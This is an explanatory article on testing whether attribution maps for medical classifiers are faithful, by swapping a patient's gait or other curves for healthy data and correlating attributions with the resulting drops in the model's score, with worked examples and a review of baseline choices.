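# Testing attribution maps by replacing a patient's data with healthy data and correlating with the change in a model's prediction

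## What does it mean for an attribution map to be faithful?

An attribution map gives each value in a model's input a number that estimates how much it contributed to the model's output. Researchers compute these maps because neural networks have too many parameters for anyone to follow a prediction by hand. In medicine, a map usually accompanies a diagnosis and colours the parts of an X-ray, an electrocardiogram (ECG) or a recording of a patient's walk that raised or lowered the model's estimate of disease. The map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model uses. One way to check this is to replace parts of a patient's data with data from healthy people and see whether the output falls most when the replaced parts have the largest values in the map.

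### A classifier and its score

A classifier for walking disorders might take six curves from a patient, the angles of both hips, knees and ankles over one gait cycle, and return the probability that the gait is pathological. In *On the Explanation of Machine Learning Predictions in Clinical Gait Analysis*, Slijepcevic, Horst and colleagues (2019) built similar classifiers from forces instead of angles, using recordings of 132 patients and 62 healthy controls who walked barefoot over two force plates. Three directions of force under each foot give six curves of 101 points each, so the input has 606 numbers and the attribution map has one value for each. People usually draw the map as colour along the curves. For example, in *Explaining the Unique Nature of Individual Gait Patterns with Deep Learning* (2018), where the networks recognised individuals by their walk, the highest values for one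 person lay in the sideways force about a tenth of the way through the stride. Single time points mean little to a clinician, so it often makes sense to treat a whole curve as one variable.

The score (the output under study) can be the probability *p* of the pathological class or its logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is the logarithm of the odds. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 have logits of 0, 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. The choice of score affects how large a change appears, because the logit keeps growing as the probability approaches 1. A fall in the logit from 1 to −1 lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.27, but an equal fall from 6 to 4 lowers it only from 0.998 to 0.982.

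Slopes shrink in the same way. The slope of the probability with respect to the logit is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 at *p* = 0.99, so a map computed from slopes of the probability fades for the patients about whom the model is most confident. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, still favor probabilities for most methods because of a problem with networks that have several classes. These networks produce one raw number per class, which many papers also call a logit, and turn the raw numbers into probabilities with the softmax function. Softmax divides the exponential of each raw number by the sum of all the exponentials, so adding the same amount to every raw number doesn't change the probabilities. Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities while the slopes of their raw numbers,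 and the maps drawn from them, differ widely. The log-odds don't have this problem because they depend only on the probabilities.

### What the attribution methods compute

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the main methods in a common notation. Here, *f* is the score, *x* is the patient's data, and *x*′ is a reference input that represents the absence of what one wants to explain, such as an array of zeros or the average of a population.

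Occlusion replaces one part of *x* with reference values and takes the resulting fall in *f* as that part's attribution. Gradient times input multiplies each input value by the slope of *f* with respect to that value. This estimates how much *f* would fall if the value were zero, assuming *f* changes linearly. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the straight line from *x*′ to *x* and multiplies the average by the difference between the value in *x* and in *x*′.

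Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. It divides the score among the units of the last layer in proportion to their contributions, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, and so on down to the input. Grad-CAM is for convolutional networks, which process images or signals through layers of local filters. It takes the filter outputs of a late layer, weights each by the average slope of the score with respect to it, adds them up, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the resulting coarse map to the size of the input. Shapley values come from game theory. To calculate them, one starts from the reference, switches the variables to the patient's values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the score, and averages each variable's changes over every possible order. The exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about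 20 variables, so people use approximations such as SHAP.

Some of these methods satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), the difference between the scores of the input and the reference. For example, suppose *f* is the product of *x*₁ and *x*₂, and both variables are 1 for the patient and 0 for the reference, so the scores differ by 1. Integrated gradients and Shapley values assign one half to each variable, for the correct total of 1. Occlusion assigns 1 to each variable, because setting either to 0 makes the product 0. Gradient times input also assigns 1 to each, so both of these methods give a total of 2 instead of 1.

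Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy completeness in general, but gradient times input satisfies it only for linear models. Occlusion and Grad-CAM do not satisfy it. LRP preserves the total score as it passes it back through the network's layers, so its attributions sum to *f*(*x*), which matches the definition when the reference has a score of zero.

Sarpong and Commey also show how a method can fail when it uses only the slope at the patient's own data. For the function 1 − e^(−5*x*), moving *x* from 0 to 1 raises the score by 0.993, but the slope at 1 is only 0.034. Gradient times input would therefore make the variable look nearly irrelevant. Integrated gradients recovers the full 0.993 because it also includes the steep part of the curve near zero.

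But completeness constrains only the total. A map that assigned the entire difference to the left ankle in every patient would be complete, but it would be wrong for nearly any model.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a hospital recorded most of its patients with hip disease in one laboratory and its healthy volunteers in another, and the cameras in the first laboratory add a faint jitter to the ankle curves. A classifier can separate the two groups very well by the jitter. If the map for a patient with a diseased hip highlights the hip curve, it is plausible because it matches what an expert would point to, but unfaithful because the model relies on a recording artefact at the ankle. A map that highlighted the jitter would puzzle a clinician but be more useful.

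*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such artefacts in an imaging technique that combines laser pulses with ultrasound. Networks could tell without error which of two devices of the same make had taken an image, even after the team had corrected the visible artefacts. The team also trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease on data in which device and diagnosis were correlated to varying degrees. When the two coincided completely, the networks predicted disease from the device alone. As the correlation grew stronger, the areas highlighted by a variant of Grad-CAM moved from the central tissue towards places such as the region above the skin, which contains device noise but no anatomy. An expert grading those maps for medical sense would have marked them down, even though they were evidence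 that the networks relied on the device.

This distinction owes much to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which is about language models, but its argument also applies here. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the map. They also reject better decisions by users as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, because a sensible-looking highlight would signal a correct answer, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge takes it for the real basis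 of a prediction about reoffending.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether a sensible-looking map goes with a correct diagnosis. For two networks and 303,768 decisions per network, they measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and how well this separated correct positive findings from false ones. They scored the separation by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the hospital that had supplied the training data, the AUROC was 0.484 for one network and 0.524 for the other. The highest at any site was 0.618, for one network on X-rays from Hanoi. This isn't a test of faithfulness, since a wrong diagnosis can have a perfectly faithful map, but it removes one common reason for trusting a map because it looks sensible.

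Gait studies have mostly checked whether attribution maps are plausible rather than whether they are faithful. Slijepcevic and colleagues compared their maps with statistical differences between patients and controls, and with a clinical expert's judgement. The statistical differences show that the highlighted parts of the curves could help a classifier, but not that this classifier used them. Son and Shin (2026), in *3D Digital Twin Visualization of Multiclass GRF-Based Gait Disorder Classification*, present their LRP maps as evidence from the model and not as clinical causes, which is right if the maps are faithful. Xiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 31 studies in *Explainable artificial intelligence for gait analysis*. Sixteen of these used methods that work with any type of model, and only one of those 16 reported how well its explanations matched the model.

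### Why one changes the input and watches the output

For a trained network on real patients, there is usually no list of true contributions to compare a map with. Annotators can't provide one, because they know the disease but not the network. Even full access to the network's weights would not determine the true contributions. In the product example above, the model is fully known, but whether each variable gets half or full credit is still a matter of convention.

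Synthetic data solve part of the problem. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), for instance, uses synthetic curves with informative features added at known positions. But a network may have learned to use only some of those features, and hospital recordings don't come with a record of where the informative features are.

We can observe how a model responds when its input changes. Changing a variable should change the model's score if the model relies on that variable, and should leave the score the same otherwise. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) even defines importance as the change in the output under an intervention on the input.

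A small experiment in *DDxBasis* (2026) uses the same logic. The researchers suspected that a classifier might be using the black corners that rotating a chest X-ray creates. The classifier ranked patients slightly better when the rotation pointed towards the right diagnosis than when it pointed away, a gap of 0.046 in AUROC. The researchers then filled the corners with the brightness of the film's border, without changing the anatomy. The gap was almost the same, at 0.051, so the corners were not its source, which inspecting a heatmap could not have established.

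Replacing a patient's hip curve with a healthy one is an intervention of this type. It gives one prediction drop per variable, which is the original score minus the score after the replacement. One weakness is that the altered recording may resemble nothing in the training data. The test also captures only one sense of "faithful". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input, and proves that established formal versions of this idea can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

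### Pearson and Spearman correlation

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any map will ever be strictly faithful and ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no. A correlation coefficient can express faithfulness as a degree. It measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely the variables' attributions and their prediction drops rise and fall together.

Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line. To compute it, one takes each number's difference from the mean of its list, multiplies the two differences within each pair, adds the products and divides by a term for the spread of both lists. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks, where the smallest value becomes 1, the next 2, and so on. It reaches 1 whenever the two lists have the same order, even if the relation is not a straight line. Rudvik and Månsson (2018), in *Evaluation of surrogate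 measures of insulin sensitivity*, show simulated data in perfect order for which Pearson's coefficient is only 0.78. *TRIAGE* gives the example of a blood-pressure drug whose first milligrams help a great deal and whose later ones add less and less. Probabilities near 1 flatten out in a similar way.

Pearson's coefficient is also sensitive to outliers, and with six variables a single outlier can determine the result. Suppose the attributions are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 5.0, and the corresponding drops in probability are 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.60. The map correctly identifies the variable with by far the largest effect but ranks the other five in reverse order. Pearson's coefficient is 0.99 and Spearman's is −0.14. Pearson's is more useful here for checking whether the map identifies the main cause of the prediction, and Spearman's for checking the whole ranking.

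Both coefficients ignore scale. Multiply every attribution by ten and neither changes, although a map that was complete before no longer is.

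## How is the test carried out, step by step?

The test works on one patient at a time. It needs a trained classifier, the patient's data *x*, and a healthy reference *h*, which is a recording in the same format from a healthy person or an average over several. With *s* for the score, the procedure is:

1. Choose a patient *x* whom the model correctly classifies as pathological, and a healthy reference *h*.
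2. Choose the score, either the probability of the pathological class or its logit, and compute *s*(*x*).
3. Compute the attribution map for *x*, using the same score.
4. For each variable *v*, replace the patient's values with those of *h*, leave the rest of the recording alone, and run the model again. Record the prediction drop, *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *v* replaced), then restore the patient's values before moving to the next variable.
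5. Aggregate the map within each variable, for example by adding up the attributions of all its time points.
6. Correlate the aggregated attributions with the drops, over the variables.

Step 1 uses a correctly classified patient because a patient the model classifies as healthy already has a low score, so replacing data can't lower it much. The two recordings must also line up, so that the fortieth point of the healthy knee curve falls in the same phase of the stride as the patient's fortieth point.

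The test records the model's score for the same class throughout, as Shanklin and colleagues specify for tests of this kind. If replacing a patient's knee curve with a healthy one changes the model's diagnosis to "healthy", one still records the score for the pathological class.

Steps 4 and 5 must group the inputs in the same way. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, did this for colour images by adding up the attributions of a pixel's three colour channels and setting all three channels to zero together. A gait curve works the same way, with time points in place of colour channels. Other rules, such as taking the maximum instead of the sum, can give different results.

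The model has to run once for the original case and once per variable, so six gait curves take seven runs. Replacing individual pixels takes far more runs. *An Explainable AI Exploration of the Machine Learning Classification*, a study of brain haemorrhages on CT scans, replaced every pixel of the image in turn, which would mean 65,536 replacements for an image of 256 by 256 pixels.

### A worked example

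Suppose a model is linear on the logit scale, so that each input value contributes a fixed weight times its difference from the healthy reference. If the patient's knee bends ten degrees more than the reference at one time point, and the weight for that value is 0.1 per degree, the value adds 1 to the logit. The model uses four variables with three time points each, and the patient's logit is 4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.982.

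| Variable | Contributions | Sum | Logit after replacement | Drop in logit | Probability after replacement | Drop in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.731 | 0.251 |
| Hip | 2, 0, −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.029 |
| Ankle | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.101 |
| Pelvis | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.982 | 0 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values, with *h* as their reference, would both return exactly these contributions as the attribution map. The summed attributions and the drops in the logit are both 3, 1, 2 and 0. Each list has a mean of 1.5, so the differences from the mean are 1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. The products of the paired differences add up to 5. Pearson's coefficient is this sum divided by a term for the spread of the two lists, which is also 5, so the coefficient is 1.00.

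The match is perfect because the effect of one variable doesn't depend on the others in a linear model. The contributions total 6, so replacing all four variables would lower the logit from 4 to −2, which is the logit of the healthy reference. In most neural networks, the effect of one variable does depend on the others, and the separate drops can add up to more than the drop from replacing the variables together, as they do for the product of two variables.

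### Probability or logit?

The last column of the table gives the change in probability for the same four replacements. The order is unchanged, so Spearman's coefficient stays at 1, but Pearson's falls to 0.95. It falls because probabilities flatten out near 1, not because the map is wrong. Replacing the knee data lowers the logit three times as much as replacing the hip data, but it lowers the probability more than eight times as much.

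The size of this effect depends on the patient's logit. With the same contributions, Pearson's coefficient for the probability drops would be 0.995 for a patient with a logit of 1 and 0.93 for a patient with a logit of 7. A study that measures probabilities could therefore report less faithful maps for severe cases than for borderline ones, even when the maps are equally good.

In this example, computing the integrated gradients map for the probability as well wouldn't fix this. The method would divide the full difference in probability between patient and reference, 0.863, in the same proportions as before, giving the knee 0.431, the hip 0.144, the ankle 0.288 and the pelvis 0. Pearson's coefficient would still be 0.95, because multiplying all the attributions by the same positive number doesn't change it.

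Redundant variables make the flattening worse. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of two cues that both support a prediction. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The left and right knee could easily be redundant in this way in a gait classifier, and both would then look almost irrelevant on the probability scale when replaced one at a time.

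At the other end of the scale, the logit can exaggerate small differences between probabilities close to 0. Suppose a patient has a probability of 0.9, and one replacement lowers it to 0.01 and another to 0.001. The drops in probability are 0.89 and 0.899, a difference few clinicians would care about, but the drops in the logit are 6.8 and 9.1. A probability rounded to exactly 0 or 1 has no finite logit. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* keeps probabilities at least 0.0001 away from 0 and 1, which limits the logit to about 9.2 in either direction. Moving that threshold between 0.00001 and 0.001 did not change the ranking of attributions. Pearson's coefficient could still change, since the threshold determines how large the most extreme drops can be.

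Studies differ in which model output they use. The CT study measured drops in probability. *GaitScreen*, which screens for abnormal gait using three ground reaction force curves, computed its SHAP values for the logit of the pathological class. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) also leaves out the final softmax when computing maps, because softmax further flattens the output.

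The raw number a network gives a class before softmax differs from the log-odds of that class. In a network with two classes, the log-odds of disease are the raw number for disease minus the raw number for health. With more classes, computing a map before or after softmax can change what it shows. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, examined a picture of an elephant for which the network's three highest-scoring classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps for the three raw numbers looked alike, since the same body parts supported every kind. The maps computed after softmax highlighted the ears, which distinguished one kind from the others. In a classifier for several gait disorders, a replacement could likewise lower the probability of hip disease either by removing evidence for it or by making knee disease more likely.

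*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tested attribution methods on models with planted triggers, whose positions are known. The methods performed consistently whether the evaluation measured changes in probabilities or in logits. Whether the maps explained logits or probabilities mattered more. Methods in the integrated gradients family did better when they explained logits, and relatives of Grad-CAM did better when they explained probabilities. The gap narrowed as the number of classes grew, which suggests that this choice matters most for a classifier with only two classes.

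The logit is usually the better choice for a test that compares sums of attributions with drops in the model's score, because contributions can add up on the logit scale. Probability is more suitable for finding which variable changed the number a clinician sees. A correlation is hard to interpret unless the study reports which score it used.

### When the drop is negative

A replacement can also raise the score, making the drop negative, when the patient's own values were evidence against disease compared with the reference. In the example, the hip's third time point contributes −1, so replacing it alone would raise the logit from 4 to 5. The drop for the whole hip curve is still positive because the first time point's positive contribution is larger.

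Statisticians call such a signed contribution the weight of evidence. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) defines it as the logarithm of the ratio between a finding's probability if the hypothesis is true and its probability if the hypothesis is false. Adding this weight to the prior log-odds gives the log-odds after the finding. A finding three times as common in healthy people as in patients has a weight of ln(1/3), about −1.1, so it lowers the log-odds of disease by about 1.1. Zintgraf and colleagues apply the term to a model's output, taking the log-odds of a class given the whole image and subtracting the log-odds when part of the image is unknown. Where the result is negative, removing that part makes the classifier more certain of the class.

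A whole variable can be evidence against disease too. For example, someone with a diseased knee might hold the pelvis steadier than the healthy reference does. Suppose the pelvis in the example contributed −0.5, −0.5 and 0 while the patient's logit was still 4. Replacing it would raise the logit to 5, a drop of −1, which matches its summed attribution. Pearson's coefficient would remain 1.00. Recording only the size of each change would turn the pelvis's −1 into +1 and lower the coefficient to 0.87, even though the map is perfect.

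This is why steps 4 and 6 keep the signs. Ancona and colleagues left out methods that produce only positive values, and found cases where removing pixels with negative attributions increased the output. A Grad-CAM map, which has no negative values, can give the pelvis a low value but can't show that replacing it will raise the score. Negative drops are also easy to miss on the probability scale, where a rise in the logit from 4 to 5 adds only 0.011 to the probability, while a fall from 4 to 3 removes 0.029.

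### Where the test comes from

Measuring importance by removal is older than the correlation step. Zintgraf and colleagues built on a 2008 method by Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko, who removed one feature at a time by averaging the model's prediction over that feature's values in the data. Zintgraf and colleagues removed whole patches of an image. In one version, they filled the patch with samples from the same location in other images, which is close to replacing a patient's hip curve with someone else's. They preferred samples that also fitted the surrounding pixels. They applied the method to brain scans from 100 people with HIV and 70 healthy people. They used the drops in the model's prediction as the attribution map, so they had no separate map to correlate the drops with.

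Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, used the drops in probability to evaluate other maps. They credit earlier work with removing features, measuring how much the predicted class's probability fell, and comparing the fall with the attributions. They added a step, computing the correlation between the two for many cases. They tested SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the case in question) and networks of their own design this way on public tabular datasets.

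Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's own networks multiply each feature by a coefficient that depends on the input, then add up the products. To remove a feature, they set its coefficient to zero and left the input unchanged. They acknowledge that other models don't allow this and that testers must change the input itself, for example by replacing pixels with black or average values. Ordinary gait and ECG classifiers also require changing the input.

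*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) added the test to a software toolkit as a routine that is almost identical to the algorithm above. The routine replaces the most important feature with a base value supplied by the user, records the new probability, restores the feature and moves to the next. It then correlates the attributions with the new probabilities and reverses the sign. This gives the same result as correlating with the drops, because *s*(*x*) is the same for every variable and subtracting from a constant only flips the sign of a correlation. The single-feature test is still in use. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) took it from another toolkit, Quantus, where it is called Faithfulness Estimate.

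Ancona and colleagues had already correlated attributions with output changes in 2017, but for sets of features. They drew 100 random sets of a fixed size *n* from each input, set the features in each set to zero, and computed Pearson's coefficient between the sum of the attributions and the change in the output. They repeated this for set sizes from one feature to about 80 percent of the features and averaged the results over a thousand inputs per dataset. They also proved that the methods they compared can match the output changes exactly at every set size only if the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature can't describe how features interact.

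Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, gave this version the definition that many later studies use:

faithfulness = corr( Σ *g*(*f*, *x*)ᵢ , *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *S* set to *x̄*) )

In this formula, *f* is the model's output, *g*(*f*, *x*)ᵢ is the attribution of input value *i*, and *x̄* is the baseline that supplies the replacement values. *S* is a set of input values, the sum runs over the values in *S*, and the correlation runs over all sets of one fixed size. There are usually too many sets to try them all, so Bhatt and colleagues sampled them at random and warned that the estimate may be inaccurate. They computed their correlations on logits.

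A catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, groups these tests with infidelity, a related measure that uses the mean squared error between predicted and observed changes instead of a correlation. Infidelity therefore also penalises a map for having the wrong scale.

The test with healthy curves is a special case of the formula when all curves have the same length. The worked example has twelve input values, three for each variable, so *S* has size three. There are 220 ways to choose three values out of twelve, and the test uses only the four that correspond to the knee, hip, ankle and pelvis. This makes the result easier to explain to a clinician, but leaves only four points for the correlation instead of 220.

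### What changes when the baseline is a healthy case

Bhatt and colleagues mention two common baselines: an input for which the model's output is close to zero, and the mean of the training data. A baseline is usually meant to represent missing information, but a healthy recording contains plenty of information, all of it evidence of health. In the example, the reference has a logit of −2, or about a 12 percent probability of disease. The drops therefore measure how much the patient's differences from this reference raised the score.

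Using healthy data as the replacement removes an ambiguity that Ancona and colleagues describe, because a healthy knee curve doesn't have to represent a missing value. A baseline of zero does, but zero is also a value that real data can have. For instance, a knee angle of zero means a straight knee, and a knee that stayed straight for a whole stride would be seriously abnormal.

But a drop of zero for the pelvis in the example could mean either that the model ignores the pelvis or that this patient's pelvis moves just like the reference's. In the second case, the model could still rely heavily on the pelvis for other patients. One patient's result isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

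The attribution method should also use the same reference as the replacements. Suppose the model does give the pelvis a weight of 0.2 per degree, and the pelvis is tilted by ten degrees at all three time points in both the patient and the reference. Replacing the pelvis data then leaves the prediction unchanged. But gradient times input uses zero as its reference, so it assigns the pelvis 2 per time point, or 6 in total. If the reference values of the other three variables are zero, their attributions stay at 3, 1 and 2, and Pearson's coefficient falls from 1.00 to −0.48. The map correctly describes the effect of tilting the pelvis from zero to ten degrees, but the pelvis's drop measures the effect of replacing the patient's tilt with the reference's identical tilt.

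On real data, the choice of baseline can change which method scores highest. Bhatt and colleagues tested a model that predicts sepsis from intensive-care records, replacing ten features at a time. With zeros as the baseline, the best method was DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. It scored 0.84, while a random-sampling approximation of Shapley values scored 0.59. With the training average as the baseline, DeepLIFT fell to 0.54 and the Shapley approximation came first with 0.58. Neither baseline was a healthy patient, but there is no reason to expect a healthy baseline to be neutral between methods.

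In lending, an approved applicant can serve as a reference in a way that closely parallels the healthy reference. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues analyse a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which compares the rejected applicant with the profile of an approved one. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in log-odds among them. The factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons. Shanklin and colleagues show that the procedure ranks possible notices to the applicant in the same order as a variant of the faithfulness correlation, which replaces groups of factors with the approved applicant's values.

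The official commentary on the US rules allows more than one benchmark for the comparison. Two examples are the average of applicants who scored at or just above the passing mark and the average of all applicants. An applicant's income might be far below one average and close to the other, so the stated reasons can change with the benchmark even when the applicant and the model stay the same.

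## Which healthy sample should supply the replacement values?

The result depends on the benchmark for patients, as it does for loan applicants. A hospital could replace a patient's knee curve with one healthy volunteer's curve, the average curve of all its volunteers, the curve of a volunteer who resembles the patient, or a model's estimate of how the patient would walk without the disease. It could also use zeros or noise instead of healthy data, as most tests on photographs do.

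### Why zeros, black pixels and noise don't mean "healthy"

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) follows the standard method for photographs, setting pixels to zero when deleting parts of an image and filling in missing pixels from a blurred copy when building an image up. A black patch can represent missing information in a photograph of a dog, but a value of zero in a medical recording may be a sign of disease.

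In oesophageal manometry, a catheter measures pressure along the gullet while the patient swallows. Weak or absent contractions appear as low pressure. Suppose the pressure in one stretch of the gullet reaches 80 in healthy people and 5 in a patient. Replacing the 5 with 80 removes the sign of disease, but replacing it with 0 leaves the sign in place, so the model's score hardly changes. Where the gullet works normally, zeros would create a sign of disease and could raise the score. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues describe the same problem for integrated gradients in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025, revised 2026). When the reference is zero, the values that show the disease barely differ from it, so they get almost no attribution. A similar problem can occur with chest X-rays, because a collapsed lung may appear as a dark region.

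An ECG of zeros is no better. Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, reject it because no physiological condition produces one, and use a resting ECG instead. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains classifiers of microscope slides, also rejects the average of the whole dataset because it tends to favour the more common class. It instead explains slides with tumours by comparing them with patches from slides without tumours.

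Another option is to replace each curve with its own average over time. *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (2026) does this for pressure sensors. It removes each signal's variation over time but keeps the differences in level between sensors. In a gait recording, it would hold the knee at one angle for the whole stride, which is very unlike healthy gait.

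These values are often not neutral for the model either. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) gave an image classifier pictures made up entirely of replacement values, and it still confidently predicted a class for most kinds of value. They also found that the values that removed more information made the images less like the training data. A drop in the model's prediction may then happen only because the input looked strange.

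### What each healthy replacement measures

There are several ways to use healthy data instead. The person whose data replace the patient's is called the donor below.

| Replacement | Question |
|---|---|
| Mean of all healthy cases | How far would the score fall if this curve were exactly average? |
| One random healthy case | How far would it fall if this curve were that person's? |
| Matched or nearest healthy case | How far would it fall if this curve came from a healthy person similar to the patient? |
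| Many healthy cases, one at a time, with the drops averaged | How far would it fall on average across healthy people? |
| Generated healthy version of the patient | How far would it fall if this patient didn't have the disease? |

Clinicians probably most want the last question answered, but nobody can check a generated curve against the truth without a recording of the patient from before the disease.

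The mean is simple and reproducible, but averaging can erase features that every healthy person has. Suppose one volunteer's knee angles at 70, 73 and 76 percent of the stride are 60, 54 and 40 degrees, and another's are 40, 54 and 60. Both knees bend to 60 degrees, but the average curve peaks at 54. A model whose prediction depends on peak knee bend might therefore score the average healthy knee as slightly stiff.

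Aligning scans before averaging them reduces this blurring. Gryshchuk, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive self-supervised learning for neurodegenerative disorder classification*, used a mean scan of cognitively normal people as the reference for integrated gradients maps of dementia classifiers. They first shifted, rotated and scaled every scan to fit a common template, but didn't warp the scans locally, so the finer folds of different brains would still not line up.

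A single donor's curve has a real peak, but it also reflects that person's quirks. A donor with an unusually stiff ankle would make the patient's ankle look less important than a donor with a supple one would.

### Semantic missingness

Geiger and colleagues compared several of these options on three medical datasets. They call their standard for a good reference semantic missingness, and it has three conditions:

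1. The classifier's output for the disease is close to neutral.
2. The reference is a plausible medical input, of the kind the model has encountered.
3. The reference is close to the patient's own data.

A black image may satisfy the first condition but fails the second. A random healthy person's scan satisfies the second but usually fails the third, because the two people differ in anatomy as well as disease. Geiger and colleagues therefore generate a healthy version of each patient, which they call a counterfactual.

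They support this with a bound on the error. Let *c* be a perfect counterfactual, which has a neutral score and differs from the patient *x* only in the features responsible for the prediction. Integrated gradients with *c* as its reference gives zero to everything else, because the method multiplies by *x* − *c*. For any other reference *b*, the bound is:

‖IG(*x*, *b*) − IG(*x*, *c*)‖ ≤ ( ½ *L* ‖*x* − *c*‖ + *G* ) · ‖*b* − *c*‖

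IG is the attribution map, the double bars denote length or distance, *L* limits how quickly the model's slopes can change, and *G* is the largest slope along the paths. Moving the reference from *c* to *b* changes the map in two ways. First, it changes the averaged slopes, because the method now follows a different line to *x*. The two lines start ‖*b* − *c*‖ apart and meet at *x*, so they are half that distance apart on average, which explains the ½. Second, it changes the difference between *x* and the reference, which multiplies the slopes, and this gives the term with *G*.

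A reference closer to *c* therefore has a smaller worst-case error, though its actual error could still be larger. Because *c* is unknown for real patients, Geiger and colleagues added tumour-shaped objects to healthy brain scans, so that the unaltered scans were exact counterfactuals. As they moved the reference from the unaltered scan towards generated versions and then towards zeros, the maps gradually got worse.

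They generated counterfactuals in two ways. The first used a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. They adjusted the code until the classifier gave the reconstructed image a 99 percent probability of being healthy. This puts the log-odds of disease at about −4.6, well below the neutral value of 0. The second used a diffusion model, which added noise to the patient's image and then removed it while steering the result towards the healthy class.

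The real datasets were manometry recordings with six classes, chest X-rays with and without a collapsed lung, and brain MRI scans with and without tumours. Geiger and colleagues evaluated the maps on 80, 263 and 277 pathological cases respectively, for which experts had outlined the diseased region. The first number in each cell of the table below is the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well high attributions identify the pixels inside the outline (1 is perfect). The second is the share of all attribution that falls outside the outline (lower is better).

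| Reference for integrated gradients | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.19 / 0.85 | 0.12 / 0.92 | 0.39 / 0.65 |
| Mean of healthy cases | 0.21 / 0.81 | 0.11 / 0.91 | 0.18 / 0.83 |
| One random healthy case | 0.18 / 0.83 | 0.07 / 0.94 | 0.28 / 0.75 |
| 50 random healthy cases, maps averaged | 0.24 / 0.82 | 0.12 / 0.92 | 0.37 / 0.74 |
| Generated, diffusion | 0.23 / 0.75 | 0.15 / 0.85 | 0.44 / 0.60 |
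| Generated, VAE | 0.32 / 0.72 | 0.13 / 0.88 | 0.45 / 0.61 |

The generated references had the lowest share of stray attribution on all three datasets. Using data from real healthy people did not always give good results. On the brain scans, black did much better than the healthy mean, probably because it contrasts strongly with the bright tumours. Even for manometry, where the argument against zeros is strongest, zeros beat blurring, noise and an image of ones. Among the three ways of using real healthy cases, averaging the maps from 50 people gave the best precision-recall result each time, though sometimes by very little.

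The generated chest X-rays also did not closely resemble healthy ones. Geiger and colleagues used the classifier's internal features to measure how far each group of images was from real healthy images. The distance was 414 for the patients' X-rays, 348 and 388 for the two generated versions, and 21 between two halves of the healthy set. The VAE did much better on brain scans, reducing the distance from 1,240 to 291.

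### From attribution maps to replacement tests

Geiger and colleagues' main results concern the reference used to compute a map, and they judge the map mostly by its overlap with expert outlines, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. On the manometry data, subtracting the generated recording from the patient's gave a precision-recall result of 0.33, slightly above the best integrated gradients map. This subtraction uses no gradients from the classifier, so good overlap alone can't show that a map reflects what the classifier uses.

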